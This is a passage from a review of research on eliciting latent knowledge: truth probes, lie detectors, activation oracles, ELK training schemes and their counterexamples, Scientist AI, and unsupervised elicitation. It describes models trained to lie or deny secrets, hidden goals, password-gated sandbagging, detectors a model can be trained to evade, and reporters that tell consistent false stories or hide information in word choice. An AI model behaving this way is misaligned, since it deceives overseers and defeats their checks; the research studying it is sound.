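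Mallen and colleagues measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. A probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's questions scored 0.87. The best method that saw only Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, the result can be expressed as the share of the gap recovered:

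$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} \approx 0.76$$

The reported figure, from unrounded scores, is 75%. When the training questions were not limited to easy ones, the best method recovered 89%.

The best method used labels together with pairs of texts like those in CCS. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, as its designers intended. Including questions that nobody can label made CCS worse, although a method that needs no labels should benefit from them. CCS was also sensitive to prompt wording. In one model, Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the gap with a single style of prompt and nothing with a mixture of styles, while the best method with labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

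The choice of layer also mattered. Probes in the middle layers usually gave the correct answer whichever name was in the prompt, while those in later layers sometimes gave the answer the model was about to output. This may be because the model first works out whether a statement is true and then changes the answer to suit Bob. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best probe on questions like those the probes were trained on, so they did not need Bob's answers to choose it.

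In this experiment, the truth can differ from what Bob believes, and the probes' outputs mostly match the truth. But the truth always matches what Alice would say, so a probe that read Alice's answer would have scored just as well. A human simulator that predicted a well-informed person's answers would also give the same answers as Alice. In some of the data sets, the prompt asks whether Bob thinks a city is the capital, so the "wrong" answer is an accurate report of Bob's opinion. The experiment is good evidence that a model can keep the correct answer in its activations while outputting a different one, but it can't show that a probe would find an answer that no person in the training data gives.

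*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses more realistic false beliefs and gets worse results. The researchers had three models answer as characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, had people review all 8,916 responses, and then tried eight probes from earlier research. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the researchers compared correct and incorrect answers from the same character.

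That comparison is important because a probe can do well by detecting the character alone if all the false answers come from conspiracy theorists and all the true ones from ordinary assistants. Within a single character's answers, it has to distinguish what is true from what that character believes. Truth and belief clearly differ in this test, and the failures suggest that the probes had often learned something other than truth. von Klinski and colleagues attribute this to training data in which truth is correlated with other features, so better data might produce better probes.

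### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not state

The quirky models gave wrong answers because researchers had trained them to. Gekhman and colleagues studied ordinary models without such training and found an average gap of 40% between the models' internal knowledge and the knowledge they expressed. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which a scoring method ranked the correct answer higher.

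Suppose a model produces two correct answers to a question about a building's location, "NYC" and "New York City", and three wrong ones. These form six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If the model's probabilities rank three of the pairs correctly, its external knowledge is 0.5. If a probe ranks five correctly, the model's internal knowledge is about 0.83, which is 67% higher.

Such a gap could arise just because the researchers chose a poor external measure, so they compared the probe with the best of several. These included the probability of producing the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model would call the answer true when asked to check it. Their definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method, which no experiment can show, but beating the popular ones makes the result more convincing.

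The hidden knowledge could be used to improve accuracy. When the researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and kept the one the probe ranked highest, accuracy was 12% higher in relative terms than with the model's single most probable answer. A further 40% gain would have been possible if the model had produced the correct answers that the probe could identify.

This study does not separate what is true from what people believe. The wrong answers are mostly the model's own guesses. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong, and there is no reason to think that people share these errors. An informed person would answer correctly, so a probe that predicted what such a person would say would also find the "hidden" knowledge.

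### Models trained to deny what they know

In 2025, researchers began testing whether they could recover information that a model uses but denies having. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to do this:

- The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word itself appears nowhere in the training data, so the model has to work it out from examples of hints.
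- The second follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols, but refuses to decode the instruction for the user.
- The third answers questions about matters such as health in a way that fits a user of one sex, but denies knowing which sex the user is.

To check that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave them tasks that required the information. The third kind of model, for instance, had to choose between two answers when the right one depended on the user's sex. All three kinds did about as well as ordinary models that had been told the secret in the prompt, and far better than ordinary models that had not. The models therefore satisfy Levinstein and Herrmann's condition that a system must use the information for its task, a condition most probing experiments do not check.

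The researchers then had a smaller language model, the auditor, guess each secret using different techniques, some of which examine the activations. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into predictions of the next word, as if the model had stopped there. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. In one example that the researchers picked for its clarity, both techniques showed strong signs of "female" while the model denied knowing the user's sex.

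Both techniques consistently improved the auditor's guesses, but methods that used only the model's text worked better. In the most successful of these, the researchers started the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let the model continue. For two of the three kinds of model, Cywiński and colleagues had also mixed ten times as much unrelated chat data into the training data. Without it, training on so few examples might have left traces in the activations that made the secrets unrealistically easy to find.

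The models in these experiments give false answers but use the true information elsewhere. They deny having the information because researchers trained them to, not because they are predicting what a mistaken person would say. Writing the start of a model's reply may draw out the truth because it gets around this training. A human simulator has no such training, so after the words "The truth is:" it might still write what a person would believe.

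In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to state the opposite of what they believed, after checking those beliefs against the reasoning the models wrote before answering. All the detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A detector that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5, partly because the checks favoured models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. The test doesn't cover models that contradict their own beliefs by repeating someone else's mistaken ones. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

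Asking a model whether its own statement was truthful may be hard to improve on. Researchers at Anthropic found that this gave an average AUROC of 0.82, even when they had trained the model to lie. Their best method, which put the question to a model fine-tuned for honesty, raised the average only to 0.88. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for detecting lies but reports that a model can be trained to evade it, and recommends using the method alongside other checks.

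### Decoders of activations

A probe tests for one thing that its designers chose in advance, such as whether a statement is true. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary language. In one test, the other model was playing a game with the secret word "tree". The fine-tuned model could name both the word and the other model's aim in the game.

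The researchers tested the oracles on tasks very different from those in their training. Even oracles with narrow training often did well, and adding other kinds of training data consistently improved them. The added data included classification tasks and a task that needs no labels, in which the oracle predicts the text that came before or after a given set of activations. Karvonen and colleagues take the results as evidence that varied training gives an oracle a general ability to put activations into words.

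An activation oracle is very similar to the reporter in the SmartVault. Both read another network's computations and learn from questions with known answers, so the oracle could fail in the same way. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes one way this could happen, called text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the text that the model was processing and answer from that text, rather than from what the model had worked out about it.

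Suppose a model reads a letter and works out from small inconsistencies that it is a forgery. An oracle that translated the model's conclusion would say the letter was forged. An oracle that reconstructed the letter and judged it the way an ordinary reader does would say it was genuine. Both oracles would give the same answer about letters whose authenticity is obvious.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes several partial remedies, including better training conversations, activations from several layers and positions at once, and text the model wrote itself. None of these directly rewards the oracle for reporting the model's conclusion where a reader would reach a different one. The secret-word game is a somewhat better test than an ordinary text, because the model never writes the word. But Cywiński and colleagues note that one can sometimes guess the word from the hints, so an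 oracle that reconstructed the hints might guess it too. The game also doesn't involve anyone with a false belief about the word, so it does not separate what the model knows from what a mistaken person would say.

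## Proposed training schemes and the counterexamples to them

Probes trained on people's labels and systems trained on people's answers may both learn what informed people believe instead of what is true. Since 2020, researchers have proposed many changes to training meant to produce a direct translator instead of a human simulator. Some give more information to the people who answer the questions, some penalise the way a human simulator reaches its answers, and some change the structure of the model.

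Most of these schemes have never been implemented. Christiano and colleagues test them in a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for any possible situation in which that method would produce a human simulator. They set such a strict standard because a method that works on today's systems might fail soon after systems surpass people, leaving little time to find another. A counterexample therefore shows that a scheme isn't guaranteed to work, though the scheme might still work on the systems people build.

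### Two answering heads

In 2021, Christiano proposed a three-step scheme. The first step addresses the possibility that a human simulator is simpler than a direct translator. In his illustration, a human simulator adds 1,000 bits to a world-model of *N* bits, and a direct translator adds 10,000, mostly to specify what words mean. But a world-model that includes people must already describe how they use words, so the direct translator repeats much of the information in the world-model.

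Christiano proposes a model with a single world-model and two heads, which are parts that turn the world-model's contents into answers. One head translates those contents directly, and the other predicts what a person would say. The first stage of setting the parameters fixes both heads and half of the world-model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. The second stage repeatedly draws the rest at random until the two heads agree on all the training questions.

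Nearly all random descriptions of people would have them using words wrongly, which would make the heads disagree, so requiring agreement rules these descriptions out. The people in the world-model therefore take fewer bits to describe once the translating head is in place, just as a second clock takes fewer words to describe if it always shows the same time as the first.

Without the agreement condition, the first stage costs *N*/2 + 11,000 bits and the second costs *N*/2. The total is 10,000 bits more than for a human simulator alone. Christiano then supposes that a random description of people has a probability of 2<sup>−10,000</sup> of using language correctly, the same as a random translating head. Requiring agreement saves 10,000 bits, and the total becomes

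$$\Big(\frac{N}{2} + 11{,}000\Big) + \Big(\frac{N}{2} - 10{,}000\Big) = N + 1{,}000$$

This equals the complexity of the human simulator. Christiano doesn't expect the condition to do better than a tie, because a model could always satisfy it by making one head a copy of the other. The condition therefore can't reduce complexity by more than the translating head added.

The second step uses two labelling processes to try to break the tie. In the simple process, a person on the scene answers the questions. In the careful process, trainers collect camera footage, many people's answers and computer records, and work out the right answer with help from AI systems. The trainers build a small data set on which the simple process is right, and a larger one that adds cases where the careful process has revealed a mistake in the simple one. The two heads have to agree on the small set, and the main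 head, which gives the system's answers, has to fit the larger one.

Christiano assumes that predicting the careful process takes 2,000 bits, twice as many as predicting the simple one, because the model would have to predict AI systems as large as itself. These are the costs of some possible pairs of heads:

| Main head | Other head | Bits beyond the world-model | Fits the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
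| Direct translator | Predicts the simple process | 11,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 | Yes |
| Predicts the careful process | Predicts the careful process | 2,000 | Yes |
| Predicts the careful process | Predicts the simple process | At least 2,000, less what agreement saves | Yes |
| Predicts the simple process | Any | – | No |

The direct translator wins if agreement saves less than 1,000 bits in the third row. Christiano thinks this is plausible because the careful process would usually confirm the simple one, so their agreement rules out few descriptions of people. He calls the assumptions as a whole "somewhat-heroic".

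Both steps fail if the labels contain mistakes that the system can predict, so the third step tries to avoid penalising honest answers. Trainers compare two of the model's own answers instead of training it on written ones, and they record a judgment only when they are confident that one is better. If people overlook a chair behind a cupboard, their mistake does harm only if the model reports the chair and they confidently mark that answer as worse. Trainers could also ask the model why they might be wrong. It might invent a convincing story, but Christiano argues that training wouldn't favour such a model over an honest one if the first two steps had worked. He offered this step as a set of hopes and thought the details of the scheme were unlikely to hold up.

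### How other models could use the same condition

Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, describes problems that came out of his work with Christiano on the first step. Most of them arise because requiring agreement is only one way to use the second stage. A model can make the second stage meet any condition by using the bits needed to state that condition, so a human simulator can save bits too.

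For example, the human simulator could require its world-model to be logically consistent. The two-headed model could do the same, but the savings might overlap, since a consistent world-model may already limit how people in it use words. If consistency already saves 4,000 of the 10,000 bits that agreement would have saved, agreement saves only 6,000 more, and the two-headed model needs 4,000 more bits than the human simulator. Hubinger calls this the composition problem.

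In a more damaging version, a human simulator could require its world-model to predict one part of each training input from another part. This could determine most of the world-model, including how people use language, so agreement would save almost no additional bits. The translating head would still take 10,000 bits to specify.

One could prevent this by checking the condition on every possible input instead of only on the training data. But people answer some questions wrongly, and on those the two heads ought to disagree. The condition must therefore apply only to questions that the people in the world-model should be able to understand. A world-model in which people understand nothing then satisfies the condition automatically, so the condition no longer favours descriptions of people who use words correctly. Hubinger calls this problem "rocks for brains" and considers it basically fatal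 to the revised version. He suggests defining a set of basic facts without referring to people, but does not work out how.

A model could also make agreement easier by simplifying the people in its world-model. It is hard to say how someone would answer questions after living for a million years, so the world-model might save bits by having people always choose to die sooner. Changing how training applies the condition could double the penalty for this trick, though that may not be enough. A more basic gap in the arithmetic is the assumption that dividing the world-model between the two stages takes no extra bits. If it does, the two-headed model needs more bits in total and loses the tie.

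These objections apply to idealised training that searches for the shortest description. They remove the reason Christiano gave for expecting a network with two heads to succeed, but they do not show that it would fail in practice.

### Giving the answerers more information

The two-headed scheme is meant to make the direct translator simpler to learn from questions that people already answer correctly. Another approach is to find questions that the human simulator gets wrong, which requires answerers who know more than the people it simulates.

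In the diamond vault example, Christiano and colleagues suggest having one person operate the equipment, try to fool others watching through the camera, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits one, while an observer thinks of three others, checks them and finds nothing wrong. This case distinguishes a direct translator, which answers correctly, from a reporter that predicts the observer's mistaken answer.

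The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a much more thorough observer, who would check all hundred. This observer would recognise every trick an operator could have devised, so the reporter fits the training answers perfectly. It fails only later, when the AI corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no person knows.

People could try to learn such facts before they label anything. AI assistants might speed up science and explain the results, so that human knowledge keeps pace with the system's. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest, but object that this approach may require too much computation. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If people can use only as much computation as the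 original system needed, they may be unable to acquire some of its knowledge, and a reporter that simulates the best-informed people they could produce would still miss tampering that relied on that knowledge.

### Imitative generalisation

Christiano's 2020 proposal, later called imitative generalisation, is meant to close this gap by using machine learning to search for knowledge that people can use. In 2021, Beth Barnes, who had worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explained it with an example about photographs of dogs.

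Suppose the labellers don't know the breeds, but they have a set of correctly labelled photographs in which all the huskies are standing on snow. In a new set without labels, some huskies are on grass. A network trained on the first set might learn that a photograph with a white lower half shows a husky. That rule would fit the labels perfectly but miss the huskies on grass. People would find it far more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

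The scheme searches for a set of background notes *z*, such as a guide to the breeds, that people find plausible and that would help them label the photographs correctly:

$$z^* = \arg\max_{z} \Big[\log P_{\text{H}}(z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P_{\text{H}}(y \mid x, z)\Big]$$

Here *P*<sub>H</sub>(*z*) is the probability people would give to the notes *z* before seeing the data *D*, and *P*<sub>H</sub>(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability they would give to label *y* for photograph *x* if they relied on the notes. The search would need far more of these probabilities than people could provide, so models learn to imitate people's judgments. If the notes about snow and the notes about wolf-like dogs fit the labels equally well, but people find the notes about dogs 1,000 times as plausible, the notes about dogs score higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9.

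People then use the best notes to label a random sample of the new photographs, and another model is trained on those labels to predict how people would label the rest. This way people, rather than a network, decide how a rule learned on snow applies to grass.

In question answering, the people who answer would use the notes to learn what a system had learned from its data. A model that predicted their answers would still be a human simulator, but it would simulate people who had much of the same information as the system. Its answers would be as good as a direct translator's, as long as the notes left out nothing important.

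The main difficulty is the size of the notes. A paragraph can describe a husky, but a large network may have learned more than a library could hold, and some of it may be hard to put into words. For example, a blind person using written notes to identify dogs would need instructions for processing an image dot by dot. People may need only a small part of the notes to label one photograph, but they have to assess all of them to judge how plausible they are. Christiano suggested that another model could answer questions about the notes or stage debates over them, though people would then need a reason to trust that model.

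Barnes considers making the notes a neural network with annotations, such as "detects dogs' ears" on a particular unit. People could run the network without following every calculation. But a unit annotated as detecting huskies might actually detect snow and still fit all the training labels. To catch the error, people would have to notice from the network's structure that snow alone can activate the unit. Nobody knows whether people can understand large networks well enough to do this.

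Christiano and colleagues describe a further counterexample, in which the notes that best predict the camera footage do not mention diamonds or robbers. People using these notes could predict every frame and still not know how to tell whether the diamond was in the room. The researchers compare this to receiving the code of a program that simulates our whole universe. People might eventually find the part of the simulation that corresponds to a diamond, and the match might be obvious once they saw it. But nobody has described a procedure that would find and recognise the match for any set of notes. Using questions with known answers to train a reporter to find it could again produce a human simulator.

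### Penalising the way a reporter works

Better answers alone may therefore not separate the two reporters, but the reporters reach their answers differently, and training could penalise the human simulator's method. Christiano and colleagues consider several such penalties, assuming that the training answers contain no mistakes. Under that assumption, both reporters fit the data equally well, so the penalty determines which one training selects.

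Penalising complexity fails for a large enough predictor, since the human simulator may then be the simpler reporter. A penalty on computation time looks more promising. To answer even one question, a human simulator has to reason through everything a person would infer from the footage, while a direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. However, if the predictor keeps track of ten trillion variables, looking up an answer may also take a long time. The penalty would then work only if the training questions required difficult human reasoning that the translator could skip. Making the questions harder is not enough, since some hard questions, such as what a message in an unbreakable code means, could be beyond both reporters. The researchers leave open whether a cleverly chosen set of questions would work.

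Another penalty depends on the order in which the predictor computes its results. Suppose a thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the screen later tears. A direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. A human simulator also needs the predicted footage, which comes later, because what people believe depends on whether the screen tears. Training could therefore penalise a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late.

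The counterexample is a more careful thief, who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it isn't yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter under pressure to answer early can stop at that point and say that the diamond is safe.

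A direct translator also depends on the details of one predictor, just as a French dictionary is useful only for French. A human simulator needs only the predicted footage, so it would work with many predictors. If training penalised reporters for working with too many predictors, a human simulator could avoid the penalty by checking whether it was connected to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it wasn't. This check can be simple if the predictor follows simple rules, even if it applies them to an enormous number of variables.

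The researchers also consider checking a reporter's answers against one another. They might compare its answers about two nearly identical break-ins, where a person could see the tampering in only one. A human simulator would report tampering only in that one, which would look suspicious. But a more elaborate simulator could work out which answers would look consistent to the people checking. The researchers suspect that a false but consistent story always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth. They are less sure that a reporter could find such a story with less computation than it would need to translate, and call their argument "very far from watertight".

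At the time, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a method could work in every case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### The prize competition

Christiano's research group then invited the public to propose schemes. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the group received 197 proposals in early 2022 and awarded a total of $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. A proposal won a prize if the judges thought it dealt with every counterexample published so far. The judges then described new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

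One group of proposals rewarded reporters for varied answers. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, even if the diamond is safe in one case and gone in another, so a reward for variety should favour the direct translator.

A human simulator can earn the same reward by choosing among possible answers at random. Suppose a person who saw the footage would think there was a 70% chance that the diamond was safe. The reporter works out this probability, then uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed, a number that determines the outcome of a random draw. It answers "safe" in 70% of such cases and "stolen" in the rest. Its answers vary with the predictor's state and seem plausible to people, but they do not depend on where the diamond is. If the human simulator was already simpler than an honest reporter, it also remains simpler with this addition,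 so the judges gave the best of these proposals only honourable mentions.

Other proposals asked for answers that would help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. The second AI would struggle to use randomly chosen answers, but the reporter could hide information for it in the choice of words. Restricting the reporter to short, consistent answers removes the simplest ways of doing this, but it could still hide information in its answers about details that the footage doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Trainers could avoid questions about the moon, but the footage may also not settle whether someone has tampered with the camera. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to proposals in this group because the counterexample needed the further pessimistic assumption that the reporter can hide information this way without too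 much computation.

One prizewinner proposed penalising sudden changes in a reporter's answers. In a hypothetical series of thefts, a thief raises a false screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The last two thefts are almost the same, but a human simulator would report only the earlier one. However, it is hard to define when two situations are almost the same. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its internal state but greatly changes what that state describes, so an honest reporter should change its answer suddenly.

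Another group of proposals formalises a common hope among machine-learning researchers that small updates are enough to keep a system honest if it is honest early in training. Trainers would produce a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and adapt the reporter to each one, penalising large changes. But a predictor may develop a completely new way of making predictions and at first use it only a little. The reporter then needs a new translation for that part, and adding a human simulator there may be simpler. The resulting system would be honest about some of its knowledge and would predict people's answers about the rest, depending on how it stored each fact.

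Some entrants wanted to train the system on answers from increasingly careful judges and rely on it to extrapolate to a perfect one. The system might instead learn to predict a judge somewhat better than any in training, who could still miss some tampering. If trainers label each answer with the judge's quality, the system may treat a quality level that never occurred in training as an error in the label. Both objections also apply to the 2026 proposal to train models under evaluators of varying quality.

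These results show that independent attempts often ran into the same obstacle. Many of the counterexamples assume that a human simulator is much simpler or faster than a direct translator, but the competition provided no evidence about whether this is true of real networks.

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues also suggested looking at why a reporter's answers are consistent. From late 2022, the group studied a related approach called mechanistic anomaly detection, which is meant to detect when a model reaches a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. The camera in the vault normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If the predictor expects the same picture because of tampering, such a method would flag this without having to translate the predictor's knowledge into human terms. To make the idea of a reason precise, the group worked on heuristic arguments, which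 estimate how a model behaves without proving it.

### Separating claims from facts

Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, would change the statements a model learns from. An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences in its training data, such as "the last bus leaves at 11:00." Scientist AI would instead learn from the statement that a certain person wrote this sentence on a certain date, which is true even if the person was wrong about the bus.

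*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. Most text enters the data as a communication act, in the form "someone claimed *x*". The plain form "*x* is true" is used for direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations, and also for hypotheses, whose truth the system has to infer. When the data contain a claim that *x*, the system must include "*x* is true" among the possible explanations of why someone made it. Users ask their questions in the plain form, because with the other form they would only learn what a person would say.

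The system, called the Predictor, estimates how probable each statement is given everything in the data. Let *P*<sub>0</sub> be the probabilities before seeing any data and *D<sub>n</sub>* a data set of *n* observations. The target for a statement *y* in context *x* is

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Suppose seven neighbours write that the last bus leaves at 11:00 and three write 11:40, and that the two times start out equally likely. The seven all copied an old timetable that has an 80% chance of still being right. The three each checked at the bus stop, a method that is right 90% of the time. The seven claims then count as one piece of evidence, with odds of 4 to 1 for 11:00. The three independent claims give odds of 0.9<sup>3</sup> to 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or 729 to 1, for 11:40. Together the odds are about 182 to 1 for 11:40. A system that imitated the neighbours or took a vote would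 favour 11:00, because most of them wrote it.

This calculation depends on knowing who copied and who checked, which the Predictor would have to infer from other data. A second component, the Explainer, would suggest statements that could explain the evidence, such as "these neighbours used the same timetable", and the Predictor would estimate the probability of each.

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor "honest" if its answers depend only on the data, its starting assumptions and its design, and not on the effects of those answers. They therefore exclude any training signal based on those effects, such as user approval. They argue that, with enough computation, the Predictor's estimates approach *P<sub>n</sub>* for statements about observable things. For other statements, they claim only that it can determine whether the probability lies within a given range. *P<sub>n</sub>* may itself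 be wrong if the data or starting assumptions are poor.

Their main theorem is about harm. It gives an upper limit on the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor by step *t*:

$$\nu_t\{Q : Q \text{ is dangerous}\} \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

*Q* is a possible Predictor. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training loss, before training favours some over others, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the factor by which training could increase that share. If the share is one in a million and training increases it at most a hundredfold, the probability is at most one in 10,000. The researchers give reasons to expect *R*<sub>shell</sub> and *C*<sub>bad</sub> to be small, but have not measured them. The argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors, which random variation is unlikely to produce. It does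 not cover harm from honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

The theorem does not show that the Predictor would report everything it knows. It would do so only if "*x* is true" kept its ordinary meaning on subjects where the data contain only people's claims. The researchers expect this because one fact can explain what many different sources wrote, and because the same language describes both the facts the system has seen and those it has to infer. They say these assumptions need testing. A human simulator could violate them by treating "*x* is true" as "well-informed people would claim *x*", which also explains what many sources wrote. The difference would matter most where informed people share a mistake.

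Friedl and colleagues state that their impossibility results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI, though they don't work through its design. Their theorem on error-free feedback rules out certainty only if training doesn't favour some capable systems over others. The argument for Scientist AI is that its training would favour explanations based on facts. The two papers, which share an author, Francis Rhys Ward, are therefore compatible. The theorem may not apply to Scientist AI if the premises about factual explanations are correct, but it isn't evidence for those premises.

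Bengio and colleagues accept that their design does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Predictor's network might contain beliefs that it never expresses as statements, or a hidden process that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They expect the consistency requirements to make such deception difficult, because every step in a written explanation needs a probability that fits the others. These requirements resemble the penalty on inconsistent answers in the vault example, which a reporter could avoid by finding a consistent false story. They argue that their limit on harm does not require a full solution, since a dangerous Predictor would have to keep up a coordinated pattern of errors that nothing in its training favors. The paper also gives no complete algorithm for the design's first stage, the conversion of text into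 claims and facts, though it states what that conversion must achieve.

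## Training schemes tried on language models

Researchers judged most of the schemes for the SmartVault by argument alone. Since 2025, several groups have fine-tuned language models to report what they know and measured the results. An experiment can show how well a scheme works on a particular model, but not that it would work on every possible system.

### Fine-tuning on labels that a model chose itself

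People's labels can contain mistakes that a capable model learns to predict. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without such labels. Their method takes a list of claims, such as possible answers to TruthfulQA questions, and searches for a set of true-or-false labels that a pretrained model finds coherent. It then fine-tunes the model on those labels. The search scores a set of labels *D* by

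$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_{i} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I(D)$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the label of claim *x<sub>i</sub>*, and *D*<sub>−*i*</sub> is all the other claims with their labels. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both labelled "true". The constant *α* sets how much predictability matters compared with consistency.

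The researchers illustrate this with two claims and their opposites: that honesty is more harmless than lying, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. Labelling honesty and correct code as more harmless scores well, because both labels follow from one idea of harmlessness. Labelling honesty and cheating as more harmless is also logically consistent, but those labels are harder to predict from each other.

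Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so the search starts with about eight randomly labeled claims. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, fixes any contradictions and recalculates the score. It keeps every change that raises the score. To escape early mistakes, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, with probability exp(−Δ/*T*), where Δ is the drop in score. *T* starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on, so a change that lowers the score by five points has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

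Wen and colleagues compared the results with fine-tuning on correct labels or, for one task, on labels from individual people. They used Llama 3 models:

| Task | Labels from the search | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Which of two assistants' replies is better? | 68.0% | 65.5% (individual people's labels) |
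| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

On the first three tasks, asking the pretrained models directly gave between 48% and 60%, and CCS probes reached between 53% and 67%.

The third task is weak evidence about truth, because the "correct" reply was the one a majority of four people preferred, so a model that predicts people's preferences would do well. TruthfulQA is more useful, since the high score shows that the search did not settle on popular myths. The blog task comes closest to a question that people can't answer. Five hired readers got only about 60% of the test pairs right, so a search that had settled on what a reader would guess should have scored about the same. It scored higher, so the model evidently used clues in the writing that these readers missed.

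The method can only find ideas that the model already has. The search did no better than guessing when the researchers decided to prefer whichever poem mentioned the sun but told the model only to judge which poem was better.

The researchers also used the method to train a chat assistant. A version of the search labelled 5,000 comparisons using the pretrained model behind Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, then trained the assistant on the reward model's scores. The assistant did about as well on average as one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's production human labels. It was better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and code. A different reward model scored both assistants, so this result doesn't measure truthfulness either. On a standard test, the reward model trained without human labels was less accurate on average than the one trained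 on them.

### When another idea is more prominent than truth

In the experiments above, the idea the researchers wanted was also the most salient one to the model. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied cases where something else is more salient. They tested prompts and probes, not fine-tuning, but one of their methods is similar to Wen's search and needs less compute. It labels examples repeatedly, each time showing the model its own labels from the previous round.

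In one experiment, a model was shown two solutions to a maths problem, one right and one wrong, and a character who agreed with one of them at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to a random solution usually reduced accuracy by less than five points. On statements from a fact-checking website, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning, even when the model was prompted to judge which were factually correct.

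These distractions also affected probes trained on easy questions with correct labels, but those probes had an advantage when nearly all the unlabelled examples were of one kind. When 99% of the computer commands in the training set were safe, no method that relied on this set scored above 0.75 AUROC at detecting malicious ones. A probe trained only on comparisons between numbers scored 0.87 with the larger of two models, but only 0.67 with the smaller.

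Combining methods helped in some cases but not reliably. Wen's full search with fine-tuning might hold up better, but this study did not test it.

### Training models to admit falsehoods

Trainers can use reliable examples of honesty about other subjects instead of searching for labels on the questions that matter. Wang and colleagues did this in the comparison in which honesty fine-tuning was among the best techniques, and they allowed no training on the subjects of the tests.

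Their training examples begin with instructions to deceive. One tells the model to act as a car mechanic who plays down dangerous faults. In half the examples, a user asks whether the model has deceptive instructions, and the model admits it. In the other half, the model has already told a driver that grinding brakes are normal, and admits when asked that this was false. The tests covered five situations in which versions of Claude give false answers:

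| Situation | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Role under pressure | Answers falsely as, for example, a campaign worker | Answers correctly without the pressure |
| Harmful purpose | Picks the wrong option when a user plans to misuse the answer | Picks the right one when the question is neutral |
| Missing password | Gets maths problems wrong | Solves them when the prompt contains a password |
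| Coded instruction | Obeys an instruction in a simple cipher but denies knowing of it | Obeys new instructions in the same cipher |
| Hidden goal | Does what it expects reward models to favour but denies it | Reveals the goal when researchers write the start of its reply |

Honesty fine-tuning raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. The best combination scored nearly 80% or higher in three situations. With the missing password, it recovered 58% of the lost performance. The hidden goal was the hardest to bring out, at 36% with fine-tuning and 10% with prompts alone. The highest possible score there is uncertain because it depends on how well that model represents its own goal.

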